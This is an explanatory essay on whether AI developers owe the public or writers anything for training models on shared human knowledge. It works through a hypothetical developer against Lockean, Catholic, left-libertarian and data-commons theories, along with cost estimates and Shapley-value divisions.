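# Do AI developers owe obligations because their models are trained on common human knowledge?

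## What training takes and how a duty could follow from it

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, train them largely on text, code, science and recorded culture. Billions of people, living and dead, produced this material, nearly always for some other purpose. The finished models are mostly private property. Political philosophers, lawyers and politicians now argue over whether using this material means developers owe something to the people who produced it, or to the public at large. The US senator Bernie Sanders gives one answer in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, where he says AI is "built on the collective knowledge of humanity".

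Thomas Aquinas, a thirteenth-century theologian, thought the goods of the earth were there to meet everyone's needs. John Locke, a seventeenth-century English philosopher, started from the premise that God had given the world to people in common. Both then had to explain how one person could rightly keep part of it from everyone else. Their successors ask the same question about companies that train AI models on *common knowledge*, which here means the accumulated public text, code, science and culture used in training, whoever holds legal rights in parts of it.

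Developers may well have other duties, because their products do harm or because the companies have grown rich and powerful. Those duties would apply wherever the training material came from, so they are a separate subject.

### How training works and what the weights keep

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its output depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or *weights*, which start out random, so the first outputs are gibberish. The training program feeds in a passage, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts each weight slightly to make that token more likely. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Predicting the next line of a proof or a letter of complaint well requires some grasp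 of proofs and complaints, and the weights gradually come to encode it.

Most of the text comes from the open web. Automated programs copy public pages into archives such as Common Crawl, which any developer can use. According to *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), most large-scale training still relies on mass-collected text, with little regard for the licences of the original works, though a few models, such as Olmo, use carefully curated collections. Developers then refine the model in a second stage called post-training. Among other things, people rate the model's answers, and developers adjust its weights to favour the answers those people prefer. Gains in capability come increasingly from this second stage, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A finished model therefore depends on both text written by people outside the company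 and work the company paid for.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 8 billion parameters whose weights fill about 32 gigabytes. Its training text, 15 trillion tokens, fills about 7 terabytes, some two hundred times as much. To measure how much a model can store of specific strings, the researchers trained small models on random bits. Random bits contain no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. Storage stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per parameter. With real text, the models stored specifics until they ran out of room, then kept less of each passage and more of the patterns that passages share.

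At that rate, the 8-billion-parameter model has room for roughly 3.6 gigabytes, about one part in two thousand of what it trained on. This extrapolates far beyond the experiments, whose largest model had 1.5 billion parameters. But *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) draws a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter from earlier studies, which would give the model room for 2 to 4 gigabytes, still a tiny fraction of its training data.

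The figure is a total, and the storage may be spread unevenly. A model may hold a much-copied passage nearly word for word and nothing recognisable of a million obscure ones. Morris and colleagues expect that nobody could reliably tell from a modern model whether the average text was in its training set. So if training takes something, copies of particular works are the smaller part of it. Paul Keller's essay for Open Future, *AI, the Commons, and the limits of copyright* (2023), argues that the taking is from the whole body of works. Removing any single work does not discernibly change the model, but without the works together it could not produce its output.

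### Secret, sold or released

Whoever has the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so in practice a developer controls its model by controlling a file. Most leading developers keep that file to themselves. It fits the legal idea of a trade secret, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intellectual Property* explains as business information valuable enough, and secret enough, to give its holder an advantage over others. A trade secret needs no registration and has no expiry date, but protection lapses if the owner makes it public, and it does not stop a rival from reaching the same result independently. A patent holder has to disclose the invention, and anyone may use it after twenty years, whereas secret weights never return to the public this way.

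Developers who keep the weights private sell access to the model. The customer sends text to the developer's computers and gets text back, but never receives the weights. In *Collective ownership of AI*, the political theorist Furendal (2024) points out that most large general models were open, but that the firms behind the most prominent ones, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, typically licensed access and kept the design details private. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and their models are called *open-weight models*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) estimates that advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best proprietary ones by only several months.

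Millbrook is a hypothetical but typical proprietary AI developer. It copied the open web without paying anyone for the text, and it spent heavily on chips, engineers and people to rate answers. It keeps its weights secret and sells access by subscription. Its competitors did much the same, and its copying removed nothing from the web. Does Millbrook owe anyone anything because of what it trained on?

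### What "commons" can mean

The answer depends partly on what sort of thing common knowledge is, and the word "commons", which both sides use freely, covers several possibilities.

Something is *non-rival* if one person can use it without leaving less for another. This doesn't depend on who owns it. A recipe is non-rival because two households can cook from it on the same night, while a loaf of bread is rival because any slice one household eats is no longer there for the other.

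A thing can be unowned, owned in common, or jointly owned. An *unowned* thing belongs to nobody, like a shell on a beach. Any walker may pick it up and, on some theories, keep it. A thing *owned in common* is open to everyone's use by right. The usual example is a public park, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) also uses to illustrate common property. People may picnic there without asking, and anyone who fences off the lawn must justify it. A *jointly owned* thing belongs to a group, and any use requires the group's collective consent. An example is a cottage that three siblings inherit on the terms that nobody stays there unless all three agree.

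Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, adopts a definition of commons as things that no one owns and everyone shares. Furendal instead writes of companies enclosing what people "originally owned collectively". A company in Millbrook's position has more to justify under Furendal's description.

If common knowledge were jointly owned, Millbrook would have done wrong by using it without asking anyone. So would every student who learned from a library book without everyone's permission. The philosopher Vallentyne (2012), in *Left-Libertarianism*, rejects joint ownership of land and minerals for much the same reason, though he thinks their value belongs to everyone in some egalitarian way. Getting everyone's consent is nearly always impossible or prohibitively expensive, so people who needed it could hardly act at all. The remaining options are that common knowledge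 is unowned or that it is owned in common. Copyright complicates both because an essay on a web page usually has a legal owner, whose rights cover the wording but not the ideas.

### The argument in premises

With those terms in hand, the case against Millbrook goes like this.

1. Millbrook's model depends on common knowledge. Without it the company could not have made the model.
2. Anyone who takes from a common stock in order to hold the result exclusively may do so only on certain conditions.
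3. Training on common knowledge and then holding the model exclusively does not meet those conditions unless the developer does something further.
4. So Millbrook owes that further thing.

The first premise, that large models depend on the public corpus, is factual and the least disputed. Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025), in *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, hold that large models could not exist without the corpus, and Williams says the same. It is harder to settle how much of a model's value comes from the corpus. Dependence by itself also creates no debt. Novelists, for example, depend on a language that other people made without owing them for it.

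The traditions supply different versions of the second premise. For Lockeans, it is the *proviso*, Locke's condition that private taking leave "enough, and as good" for others. In the Catholic tradition that runs from Aquinas to Pope Leo XIV's encyclical, it is the principle of common use, under which people may hold goods privately but must use them so as to meet others' needs. Left-libertarians believe that each person fully owns himself or herself and that everyone has an equal claim to resources nobody made. On one common version of this view, whoever takes more than a fair share must compensate the rest. The intellectual-property version starts from the limits that law already places on exclusive rights. Patents and copyrights expire, and Crowcroft and colleagues infer from this that knowledge ultimately belongs to the public.

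Each tradition sets a different condition, so the third premise has to be tested separately for each one. For example, Millbrook might leave enough and as good for others but still have more than an equal share.

A sceptic can deny the second premise. Some libertarians, such as Murray Rothbard and Jan Narveson, put no conditions on taking unowned things, as long as the taker doesn't violate anyone's rights over their own person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism* describes this view as unpopular even among libertarians, because people who arrive after everything has been taken may have no freedom left to exercise. A sceptic can also question whether any debt is owed to the public. In 1855 the American lawyer Lysander Spooner asked how "society" could have come to own ideas that it neither produced nor bought, and those who say that Millbrook owes the public need to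 answer him.

The sceptic has a better chance against the third premise, because data are non-rivalrous, meaning that one company's use leaves no less for others. Furendal aptly compares data to a stream on which companies build hydroelectric plants. Each company owns the electricity it produces, and the water flows on for the next plant. Locke thought that a man who drinks from a river takes, in effect, nothing from anyone else. Even Williams, who calls the industry's conduct theft, concedes that "in a limited view" the existing commons are left untouched. If the condition is only that nobody end up with less to use, Millbrook seems to have met it as soon as it finished copying.

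Defenders of a duty can answer in two ways. They can argue that training does diminish the common stock, for instance because AI output drives out the human writing that fed it. Or they can argue that the condition requires more than leaving others no worse off, and that people with a claim on the stock should share in what someone makes from it. Much of the dispute over Millbrook is about whether defenders can supply the evidence that the first answer needs or the theory of property that the second needs.

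Non-rivalry is also a problem for Millbrook. Its weights are as easy to copy as any web page, so secrecy rather than natural scarcity keeps them from the public. That does not give the public a right to them. Critics of arguments from non-rivalry to open access, including the philosophers Adam Moore and Kenneth Himma, reply that private medical records are non-rival too, and nobody concludes that they should be open to all. Running the model, however, is rival, because it takes chips and electricity, and an hour of computing that serves one user cannot serve another.

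### Would the duty vanish?

Arguments about AI companies tend to combine several complaints. One way to separate them is to imagine that Millbrook had built the same model, with the same abilities, price and secrecy, using only material that it wrote itself or bought from willing sellers. If the duty would disappear in that case, it rests on the origin of the material; otherwise, it rests on something else, such as harm, power or wealth.

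Furendal offers four reasons for some collective ownership of AI. One is that companies enclosed a digital commons, a reason that would no longer apply if they had bought all the data. The other three concern what AI may do to the welfare state and to democracy, and would still apply. He finds the case for collective ownership most compelling when it rests on concentrated power, so by his own account the origin of the data is not the strongest reason. Crowcroft and colleagues make one argument about origin, that AI systems are trained on knowledge citizens made public, and another about effects, that unequal access will entrench inequality.

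The test also works in reverse. A weak, unprofitable model that threatens nobody could be built from the same web pages as Millbrook's. If a model's origin creates a duty, this model's maker has one too, though that duty may be very small.

The test is harder to apply to knowledge that no one can sell. Buying a physics textbook settles what the buyer owes its author, but the author did not invent physics and cannot sell it. Even if Millbrook had paid for every page, it would still have drawn on mathematics, languages and discoveries whose makers are long dead. The argument from origin therefore combines two claims, one by living writers and artists and one by the public at large. The first disappears once Millbrook pays them, but the second may remain because the sellers did not own this shared knowledge.

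That second claim is more ambitious, and it faces an objection. Moore argues that all arguments from shared culture may put too many people in debt. If drawing on the common inheritance puts Millbrook in debt, it should do the same to the textbook's author and to every engineer. The defender must either accept that everyone owes a small debt or show how Millbrook differs. The difference might be scale, or it might be secrecy, because the textbook's author published and Millbrook did not.

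### Access, payment and a say in control

If the argument succeeds, Millbrook's further obligation could be to provide access to the model, payment, or a say in how the company controls it. Crowcroft and colleagues argue for access, by analogy with public libraries, which lend books to people who could not buy them. Open Future proposes a levy on commercial systems trained on large amounts of public content, with the proceeds supporting the digital commons or other efforts that benefit humanity. Sanders wants both payment and control.

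Meeting one of these obligations does not meet the others. Millbrook could publish its weights without paying anyone, which would do little for people who lack the computers to run them, or it could pay a levy and still make every decision itself. Furendal thinks the argument from the commons alone supports no more than compensation, and a cash grant to every citizen might satisfy it without changing who owns the company.

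This section first covers what training took, from whom, and how much it matters to the result. It then covers conditions on taking, starting with Locke's and the question of whether other people are left worse off, followed by Aquinas's and the left-libertarians'. After those it covers copyright and unjust enrichment, which is the legal ground for making someone give up a gain unfairly obtained at another's expense. Payment, access and control come later, because how much is owed and who is entitled to use the models depend on whether there is a debt and what kind it is.

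## Establish what was taken, from whom, and how much it matters

Millbrook's training files would hold at least six kinds of material, with different people behind each.

Some of the training text is in the public domain, because its copyright has expired or it never had any. This includes Darwin's books, nineteenth-century newspapers, and the opinions of American federal judges. Nobody living can complain on their own behalf when Millbrook copies them. There is a lot of this text. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel 2025) lists three collections of public-domain and permissively licensed text, each with hundreds of billions to trillions of words. The text in them differs drastically in style and subject matter from ordinary web pages.

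Openly licensed work, such as Wikipedia and free software, still has owners, who have given everyone permission in advance, often with conditions. People who adapt a Wikipedia article must credit it and release their version on the same terms. Programmers who build on code under the GNU General Public License and distribute the result must license it the same way. Kandpal and Raffel suggest that permissive licences weaken any duty to pay, which seems right where the author asked only for credit. But a programmer who chose the GNU licence waived payment and asked for reciprocity instead, and Millbrook gives nothing back when it keeps its weights secret. Courts may decide that weights are not legally a version of the code, but the programmer's complaint would still make sense.

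Copyright attaches automatically to nearly everything else on the open web, from news stories to forum posts. The writers put it there for people to read. A site's owner can formally refuse copying only through robots.txt, a file listing the pages that automated programs should leave alone. More and more sites use it to block AI developers, but Kandpal and Raffel cite evidence that developers routinely ignore it. Few web pages record their author in a form a machine can read, so a developer who wanted to pay these writers could not find most of them.

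The use of pirated copies is a separate grievance. Books3, a collection that many developers used, came from a pirate site and contains hundreds of thousands of books, including at least one by the economist Gans, who discusses it in *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle a suit over pirated books. If Millbrook had bought one copy of each book, that would have resolved the complaint about piracy but not the one about training.

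Developers have also bought access to text from *The Atlantic*, Vox Media, the academic publisher Wiley and the discussion site Reddit. Payment seems to settle the claim based on origin, except that the seller is not always the writer. Reddit, for example, was paid for posts its users wrote.

The remaining kind is text that models generate. A developer may have one model write exercises for another, or have a model attempt thousands of problems and train it on the successful attempts. Nobody outside the company wrote this text, but the model that wrote it learned from text that outsiders wrote. If using generated text cancelled every claim, Millbrook could escape its obligations by training one model on the web and a second on the first model's output. So a claim based on common knowledge should still hold, though it becomes harder to trace, while a claim based on the copying of one particular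 essay mostly will not.

### What developers disclose

Nobody outside the companies knows how much of a frontier model's training text falls under each heading. Kandpal and Raffel observe that most developers reveal only the size of their data. They still conclude that the vast majority of it comes from writers who have not been paid. They infer this from the general practice of copying the web, not from an audit.

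The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. That day, the AI Accountability Lab reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* that finding the summaries had taken a lot of manual searching, and that it had come across some, including Google's and Anthropic's, more or less by accident. The lab has since found 80 summaries, and its *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 46 models that seem to have none. Many of the summaries it found are vague or incomplete.

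Even a completed EU form does not show the mix of training data. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* examines the first summary from Elon Musk's company xAI. The summary puts Grok 4.5 in the largest size band for text, images, audio and video, and reports using all six of the template's source categories. The answers on sources distinguish providers, but the size bands are so wide that very different models fall in the same one. Elsewhere, companies usually disclose a sentence in a technical document about, in Maynard's paraphrase, "a proprietary mix of publicly available information, licensed data" and data the company made itself. A Californian disclosure law has produced similarly vague disclosures. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic responded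 with broad descriptions and no details of particular datasets.

Kandpal and Raffel report that recent leading models use increasingly educational, high-quality text. Williams notes that companies keep reusing the same public archives while spending more and more on proprietary data. Kandpal and Raffel also cite research putting training sets at only a small fraction of the text that search engines index, so Williams goes too far in saying that, to a good approximation, the major models train on the entire internet. A blogger therefore can't be sure that Millbrook used her blog, and Millbrook, which does know, has a commercial reason to keep quiet.

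### What each kind of ownership would allow

Individual ownership gives a claimant the most control. If a novelist owns her novel, she can refuse to let Millbrook use it or name a price. But she owns the novel's wording, not the English grammar, historical facts or plot conventions in it, which are much of what Millbrook wants.

If common knowledge is unowned, nobody can demand anything merely because Millbrook used it. People can at most object to how Millbrook keeps the results, and only if they accept some condition on taking, such as Locke's. If people own the knowledge in common, they still can't stop Millbrook from reading it, but they can insist that it stay open to everyone else and ask Millbrook to justify shutting them out of what it made.

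Joint ownership carries a veto, which is unworkable for humanity as a whole but works much better for small groups. The Open Data Institute points out that in some cultures the community owns its stories, dances and art. Suppose a village keeps a ceremonial song to itself and a visitor posts a recording. The village could reasonably say that Millbrook should have asked, since asking one village would have been feasible. *Data commons* (Van Maanen, Ducuing and Fia, 2024) offers a modern version of the idea, defining a data commons as a community that governs its data together, which is more like a club with rules than a resource open to everyone.

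The corpus has no single owner or kind of ownership, because the web page, the village song and the rules of algebra have different claimants who can ask for different things. Botero Arcila argues in *Who Owns Generative AI Training Data?* that societies should govern data more like a commons than as property, with exceptions for privacy and security, partly because one person's use of data doesn't leave less for others. That is a sensible default, but it mainly supports open use, which benefits Millbrook as a user.

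### Risse and the open sea

None of these readings quite fits what Millbrook most wanted. Morris and colleagues found that a large model keeps little of any one passage but a great deal of what passages have in common. Those common patterns exist because millions of people wrote, and no single person is their author.

In *Data as Collectively Generated Patterns* (2021), the Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse proposes that data are patterns that people generate together. He reviews the usual analogies, which treat data as oil, intellectual property, part of one's person, salvage or labour, and rejects the idea that data must be equivalent to something whose ownership we already understand. In a later chapter, *Data as Social Facts* (2023), he argues that people should own such patterns collectively. He means moral ownership, a claim about who ought to control them, so his argument doesn't depend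 on existing law.

His model is Hugo Grotius, the Dutch jurist whose *The Free Sea* (1609) denied that any power could own the ocean. Grotius had two main reasons. Property begins when someone takes hold of a thing and keeps others off it, which nobody can do to an ocean. Nobody needs to, either, because one ship's passage leaves the sea just as fit for the next. A field is different, since one family's crop takes up ground another family would have used.

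Data patterns resemble the sea in that one party's use neither shuts others out nor uses them up. If Millbrook learns how English speakers write a letter of complaint, a rival can still learn the same thing from the same letters, and the pattern remains intact. So, on this view, nobody should be able to claim the pattern as private property, and the people whose behaviour produced it should decide how it is used.

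The theory's main strength is that the pattern it identifies matches what training extracts, which explains how something could belong to the public even if each author had sold every page. It also fills a gap in European data policy. According to *Socializing Data Value* (Gurumurthy and Chami, 2021), that policy gives individuals something like ownership of their personal data, while the rest becomes the private property of whoever processes it. The policy does not address what citizens and communities might be owed for that data.

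But Grotius's argument for a free sea protects merchants too. He was defending Dutch traders against Portuguese claims to a monopoly on the route to the East Indies, and those traders kept their profits. Followed strictly, his argument entitles Millbrook to train on web pages. It would condemn Millbrook for closing them off to others, but the pages are still there. What Millbrook keeps secret is more like a navigator's chart. Someone who spends years surveying a coast may surely keep the chart, even though nobody owns the coast.

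Risse's defender should reply that the chart analogy understates how much people depend on the weights. A sailor can use the sea without the chart, but an ordinary person can't use the patterns in fifteen trillion tokens without a model, because they become usable only after someone has spent a fortune on computing. If a handful of firms hold the only working forms of something that everybody owns, then in practice they control it. This reply has merit, but it depends on models being expensive and held by few firms. If a hundred universities released equally good models, the complaint would disappear even though the patterns would have the same origin.

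Making something also doesn't automatically mean owning it. The patterns are supposed to be common because everybody made them, so Grotius's case for a common sea, which nobody made, can't support that claim. People walking to work may together wear a path across a meadow without meaning to. Perhaps they may go on using it, but it would be odd for them to bill a photographer who sells a picture of it. A case for obligations to the producers therefore needs a reason why unintended joint production entitles them to more than continued use.

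Finally, collective ownership may entitle people to less than its supporters hope. Olsthoorn's *Common ownership of the earth and the social contract* quotes Risse's account of humanity's ownership of the earth, which holds that everyone should have an equal opportunity to meet basic needs, so far as that depends on the resources in question. Applied to data patterns, this would give a person some claim to use a model for, say, medical advice where there is no doctor, but it would not give anyone a dividend.

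### A nation or everyone

Sanders says the knowledge came from humanity, but a US law would most naturally make the American public, rather than all of humanity, an owner. OpenAI has said, in a statement that Gans quotes, that it wants its models to learn from "every language, culture, and industry". A Kenyan who edits Wikipedia contributed in the same way as an editor in Ohio, and has the same claim based on where the knowledge came from.

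A nation is a practical claimant because it has a treasury, courts and lists of citizens, and humanity as a whole has none of these. A government might therefore collect its own people's share, as a lawyer collects one heir's portion of an estate. Some national contributions are also easy to identify, such as publicly funded research or a state broadcaster's archive. Neither point entitles one country to the whole. If Washington took half of Millbrook for Americans alone, it would be relying on its power to tax and regulate companies on its territory, which it would have even if Millbrook had trained only on its own documents.

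"Humanity" can mean the people who contributed knowledge or the people who inherit it. Payment by contribution would favour those who wrote a lot online, who tend to be richer and to write in English. A farmer who has never posted anything would get nothing. On the inheritance reading, the farmer and the blogger have the same claim to algebra, since neither invented it, and the theory of equal shares in inherited goods applies. The contribution reading seems more natural for recent writing, and the inheritance reading for old knowledge. People arguing about what AI companies owe "the public" usually shift between the two.

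### What the text would cost

Kandpal and Raffel made the best-known attempt to price the corpus. For each of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, they estimated the cost of hiring people to write its training text from scratch. They counted words without considering quality, and assumed that workers write 30 words a minute, which leaves almost no time to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries.

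At thirty words a minute, or 1,800 an hour, a word costs about a fifth of a cent and a trillion words cost about $2.1 billion. At that rate, a novel costs $150 and the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* costs $85,560, though the fifteenth edition actually cost about $32 million before printing.

Even so, for every model the text would have cost at least ten times as much as the training run, counting hardware, energy and in some cases staff. The headline range is 10 to 1,000 times. The ratio was 300 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 6,000 for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which is far above the range largely because its training run was so cheap. At eight of the ten companies the researchers checked, the text would have cost more than a tenth of a year's revenue, and at three of them more than a full year's revenue.

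This is a replacement cost, which can be far higher than the text's value. Hiring people to retype every spam email ever sent would cost a fortune, but the result would be worth little. If Millbrook lost its corpus, its loss would be the cost of replacing the text or the profit it would have to give up, whichever was smaller. It also wouldn't replace the text word for word. Kandpal and Raffel cite work showing that a developer can train on the same text four times with little loss of quality, and can filter a large collection down to a small, good one. The writers were writing anyway, so they may accept far less for a copy than a wage for writing it again.

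Williams goes further, concluding that the training materials account for most of the models' value and that the work done inside the companies is "incidental" by comparison. This conclusion is not independent evidence, because its only quantitative support is Kandpal and Raffel's estimate, and Williams treats that estimate of cost as a measure of value without arguing for doing so. Williams also points out that competing companies all build on the same public archives. This shows that the archives are necessary, but it also suggests that they don't explain why one company's model outperforms another's.

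### Growth and level

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, seems at first to contradict Williams flatly. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he says that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, used fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and later training all need it, according to a fuller report in Chinese, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

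In his figures, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had practically the same pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general ability. The difference came from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 against 137 for GPT-4.5, although GPT-4.5 predicted text better.

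None of this shows how much of a model's ability comes from the corpus, because Kaplan compared algorithms with computing power to explain growth. Suppose a valley's soil stays the same for fifty years while farmers adopt better seed, and the harvest triples. Better seed explains all of the growth, but there would be no harvest in any year without soil.

Suppose, as a simplification, that capability equals A × D, where A stands for methods and D for the corpus. If D is constant and A doubles, capability doubles, and the whole increase is due to methods. But if D is zero, capability is zero whatever A is. Because the two factors multiply, there is no meaningful percentage of capability that comes from the corpus, just as no percentage of a rectangle's area comes from its width.

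Methods are also not entirely separate from the corpus. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that each year developers need about six times less computing to reach the same capability, and credits this to better software. Some of those improvements were better ways to use text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* includes among them the 2022 correction of an earlier rule for sizing models. The earlier rule, named after Kaplan, had led developers to build models too large for the amount of text they used. The correction was to train smaller models on more text, so it counts as algorithmic progress even though it meant drawing more heavily on the corpus.

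### Dividing a joint product

Economists call something like Millbrook's model a joint product, because making it took both the corpus and the company. One well-known way to divide the proceeds is the Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. To calculate it, economists consider every order in which the parties could join, one at a time. Each party's share is the average amount it adds when it joins, taken over all those orders.

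If the corpus and Millbrook are worth 100 together and nothing apart, whichever is counted first adds nothing, and the other adds 100. Each adds 50 on average across the two possible orders.

If a competitor, Larkfield, could make the same model from the same corpus, the total would still be 100, because two such models are worth no more than one. The corpus adds 100 whenever at least one company is already there, which happens in four of the six possible orders, so its share is 66.7. Millbrook adds 100 only when it comes after the corpus and before Larkfield, which happens in one order, so it and Larkfield each get 16.7. With ten interchangeable companies, the corpus gets about 91 and each company gets less than 1.

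Larkfield's arrival made Millbrook easier to replace but did not make the corpus more useful. The split would change again if Larkfield could make only 60 from the corpus, or if Millbrook could have built a lesser model, worth 40, from material it had bought or written itself.

| Situation | Corpus | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Millbrook alone | 50 | 50 |
| Millbrook and an equal competitor | 66.7 | 16.7 each |
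| Millbrook and a weaker competitor | 60 | 30 and 10 |
| Millbrook alone, able to make 40 without the corpus | 30 | 70 |

All four rows could describe the same model, with the same weights and training files. So a claim that the public or a company made "most" of a model depends on what else the companies could have done and on accepting Shapley's rule as fair, and doesn't measure anything inside the model. The rule treats equally necessary parties equally, which is attractive, but someone who thinks effort or risk should earn more will reject it. Someone may also deny that contribution creates debt, on the grounds that novelists, for example, owe no one for their language. Kandpal and Raffel give the example of a programmer who wins a promotion thanks to a blog post, and hardly anyone thinks she owes its author part of her raise.

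The table also treats the corpus's billion writers as a single party. If it counted each writer separately, Keller's point that removing any single work makes no discernible difference would put every writer's contribution at zero, and the total would also be zero. OpenAI relied on the same point when it told the public that no single source, including the *New York Times*, was significant for what its models were meant to learn.

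Shapley's method does better because it also counts the orders in which a writer joins before there is enough text. Suppose there are a billion writers and Millbrook needs the work of any half of them. Then Millbrook gets half the value and the writers share the other half, so if the model is worth $100 billion, each writer gets $50. If a tenth would be enough, each gets $10. In practice, nobody can work out such figures for real texts. Measuring one text's effect exactly means training the model again without it, and Kandpal and Raffel judge many of the known shortcuts impractical at this scale and those that need the least computation too inaccurate for deciding who gets paid.

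An individual writer's claim based on contribution alone is therefore very small, even though writers are indispensable as a group. A large claim has to come from the group, and the arithmetic depends on the unexamined assumption that a billion strangers form one.

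## Test the taking against Locke's conditions

A billion strangers may be too loose a group to claim payment from anyone. Locke's older approach starts with the person who takes something, so nobody has to count the contributors. In *Of Property*, the fifth chapter of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he asked what someone must do, and what he must leave for others, before part of a common stock becomes his own. If Millbrook has met those conditions, it owes the public nothing for what it took, however much the corpus contributed to the model.

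### Acorns, turf and river water

The chapter is partly an answer to Sir Robert Filmer, who defended the divine right of kings. Filmer argued that mankind could never have agreed on how to divide the earth, and took this as evidence that God had given it to Adam and then to the kings who were Adam's heirs. Locke replied that God gave the earth to everyone in common, and that individuals could still come to own parts of it "without any express compact of all the commoners". He argued that people would have starved if they had needed everyone's consent before they ate.

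Locke held that labour makes a thing one's own. Each person owns himself and therefore his labour, and a man who gathers acorns under an oak has joined some of that labour to them. If picking them up did not make them his, Locke argued, then boiling or eating them could not either. The labour need not be the owner's, since Locke also claimed the turf that his servant had cut.

Under Locke's proviso, labour gives a title only "where there is enough, and as good, left in common for others". The man in Locke's example who drinks from a river meets this condition.

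Locke also held that a person may take only as much as he can use before it spoils, and that anything beyond this "is more than his share, and belongs to others". If his venison rots, he has robbed his neighbours. Because the rule only limits spoilage, he may swap plums that would go bad in a week for nuts that last a year, or swap his sheep for gold and keep as much gold as he likes.

The duty of charity comes from the *First Treatise*, where Locke says that someone in extreme want, with no other way to live, has a right to part of another's surplus. The legal scholar Gordon (1993), in *A Property Right in Self-Expression*, counts this among the duties that bind every owner, as long as sharing does not put the owner's survival at risk.

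Locke wrote his conditions with food and land in mind. Chatterjee notes in *Intellectual Property, Independent Creation, and the Lockean Commons* (2022) that Locke opposed renewing the law that gave London's Stationers' Company control of publishing in 1694, and that he did not connect his theory of property to authors' rights. He also objected to exclusive rights in books that had been in print for fifty years. Later writers extended his conditions to works of the mind, and the result for Millbrook depends on whether one applies them to the texts it copied or to the weights it keeps.

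### The texts

Millbrook claims no ownership of the web pages it copied. It left as much and as good for others, since it left the pages themselves in place. Nothing spoiled, either, because although Millbrook may throw away most of what it downloads as repetition and advertising, it throws away only its own copies. A person in desperate need gains nothing from Millbrook's copy of a page that he can open himself.

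So Millbrook easily meets Locke's conditions if the pages were common. But many of them had owners, and Locke objected to taking the results of someone else's work. He wrote that a man who could have good free land but wants his neighbour's improved plot "desired the benefit of another's pains, which he had no right to".

Gordon builds an example on this remark. A woman gathers a pile of wild apples, leaving plenty on branches that anyone can reach. A stranger takes her pile. He could easily have picked his own, so he took hers only to save himself the work. Gordon calls a commercial copier with the same motive a "stowaway", and thinks an author might have a right to stop him even where she could not stop a scholar or a parodist.

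Millbrook resembles Gordon's stowaway in that it saved itself work, and Kandpal and Raffel's estimate of what the text would cost to write gives a rough idea of how much. But the stowaway has no interest in the content of what he copies, whereas Millbrook wants the physics in the physics pages. The writers also still have their text, while the gatherer lost her apples. Gordon answers that copying can harm an author who keeps her copy, if it defeats the purpose she was working for. A composer who lives on sales is as badly hurt by bootleg recordings as by a burglar who takes her food. By this argument, a novelist whose readers now buy imitations written by a model has a complaint, but a retired engineer who answers strangers' questions about boilers because he enjoys it has hardly any. Whatever one decides about Millbrook's motive, these complaints belong to particular writers and not to the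 public.

Wikipedia and free software raise a different problem because they resemble the shared land of English villages. Locke said that nobody could fence off any of that land without the consent of his fellow-commoners, because it was "left common by compact", meaning by the law of the land. His reasons were that the compact binds people and that fencing off part of a common makes the rest worth less to the other villagers. Training a model on Wikipedia removes none of its articles, so only the first reason applies. Its contributors have agreed on the terms under which everyone may use their work, and if Millbrook broke the terms of a licence, it wronged the people who had relied on them. This obligation is to a particular community and is much narrower than a debt to humanity.

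### The weights

Millbrook does claim the weights for itself, and its claim to have added labour is good. Its engineers wrote the training program, and people rated thousands of answers. They worked for wages, but so did the servant who cut the turf in Locke's example, and Locke still counted the turf as the master's.

Locke's figures for labour's share of value do not easily support developers' claims to their models. He estimated that labour accounts for nine tenths of the value of the earth's useful products, and in most cases ninety-nine hundredths, but he assumed that nature supplied only "almost worthless materials". An encyclopaedia is already valuable before a developer trains a model on it. Locke also counted all the labour behind a loaf of bread, from the people who broke the oxen, dug the iron and felled the timber for the plough to the ploughman and the baker. Counting the labour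 in Millbrook's model the same way means including the work of the people who wrote its training text.

That does not yet show that Millbrook owes the writers anything. The baker owes the ox-breaker nothing because somebody already paid the ox-breaker. Nobody paid most of the writers, but many of them let anyone read their work for free, and someone who gives a thing away can't later ask for a share of what others make from it. The two sides dispute whether the writers gave their work away for this purpose.

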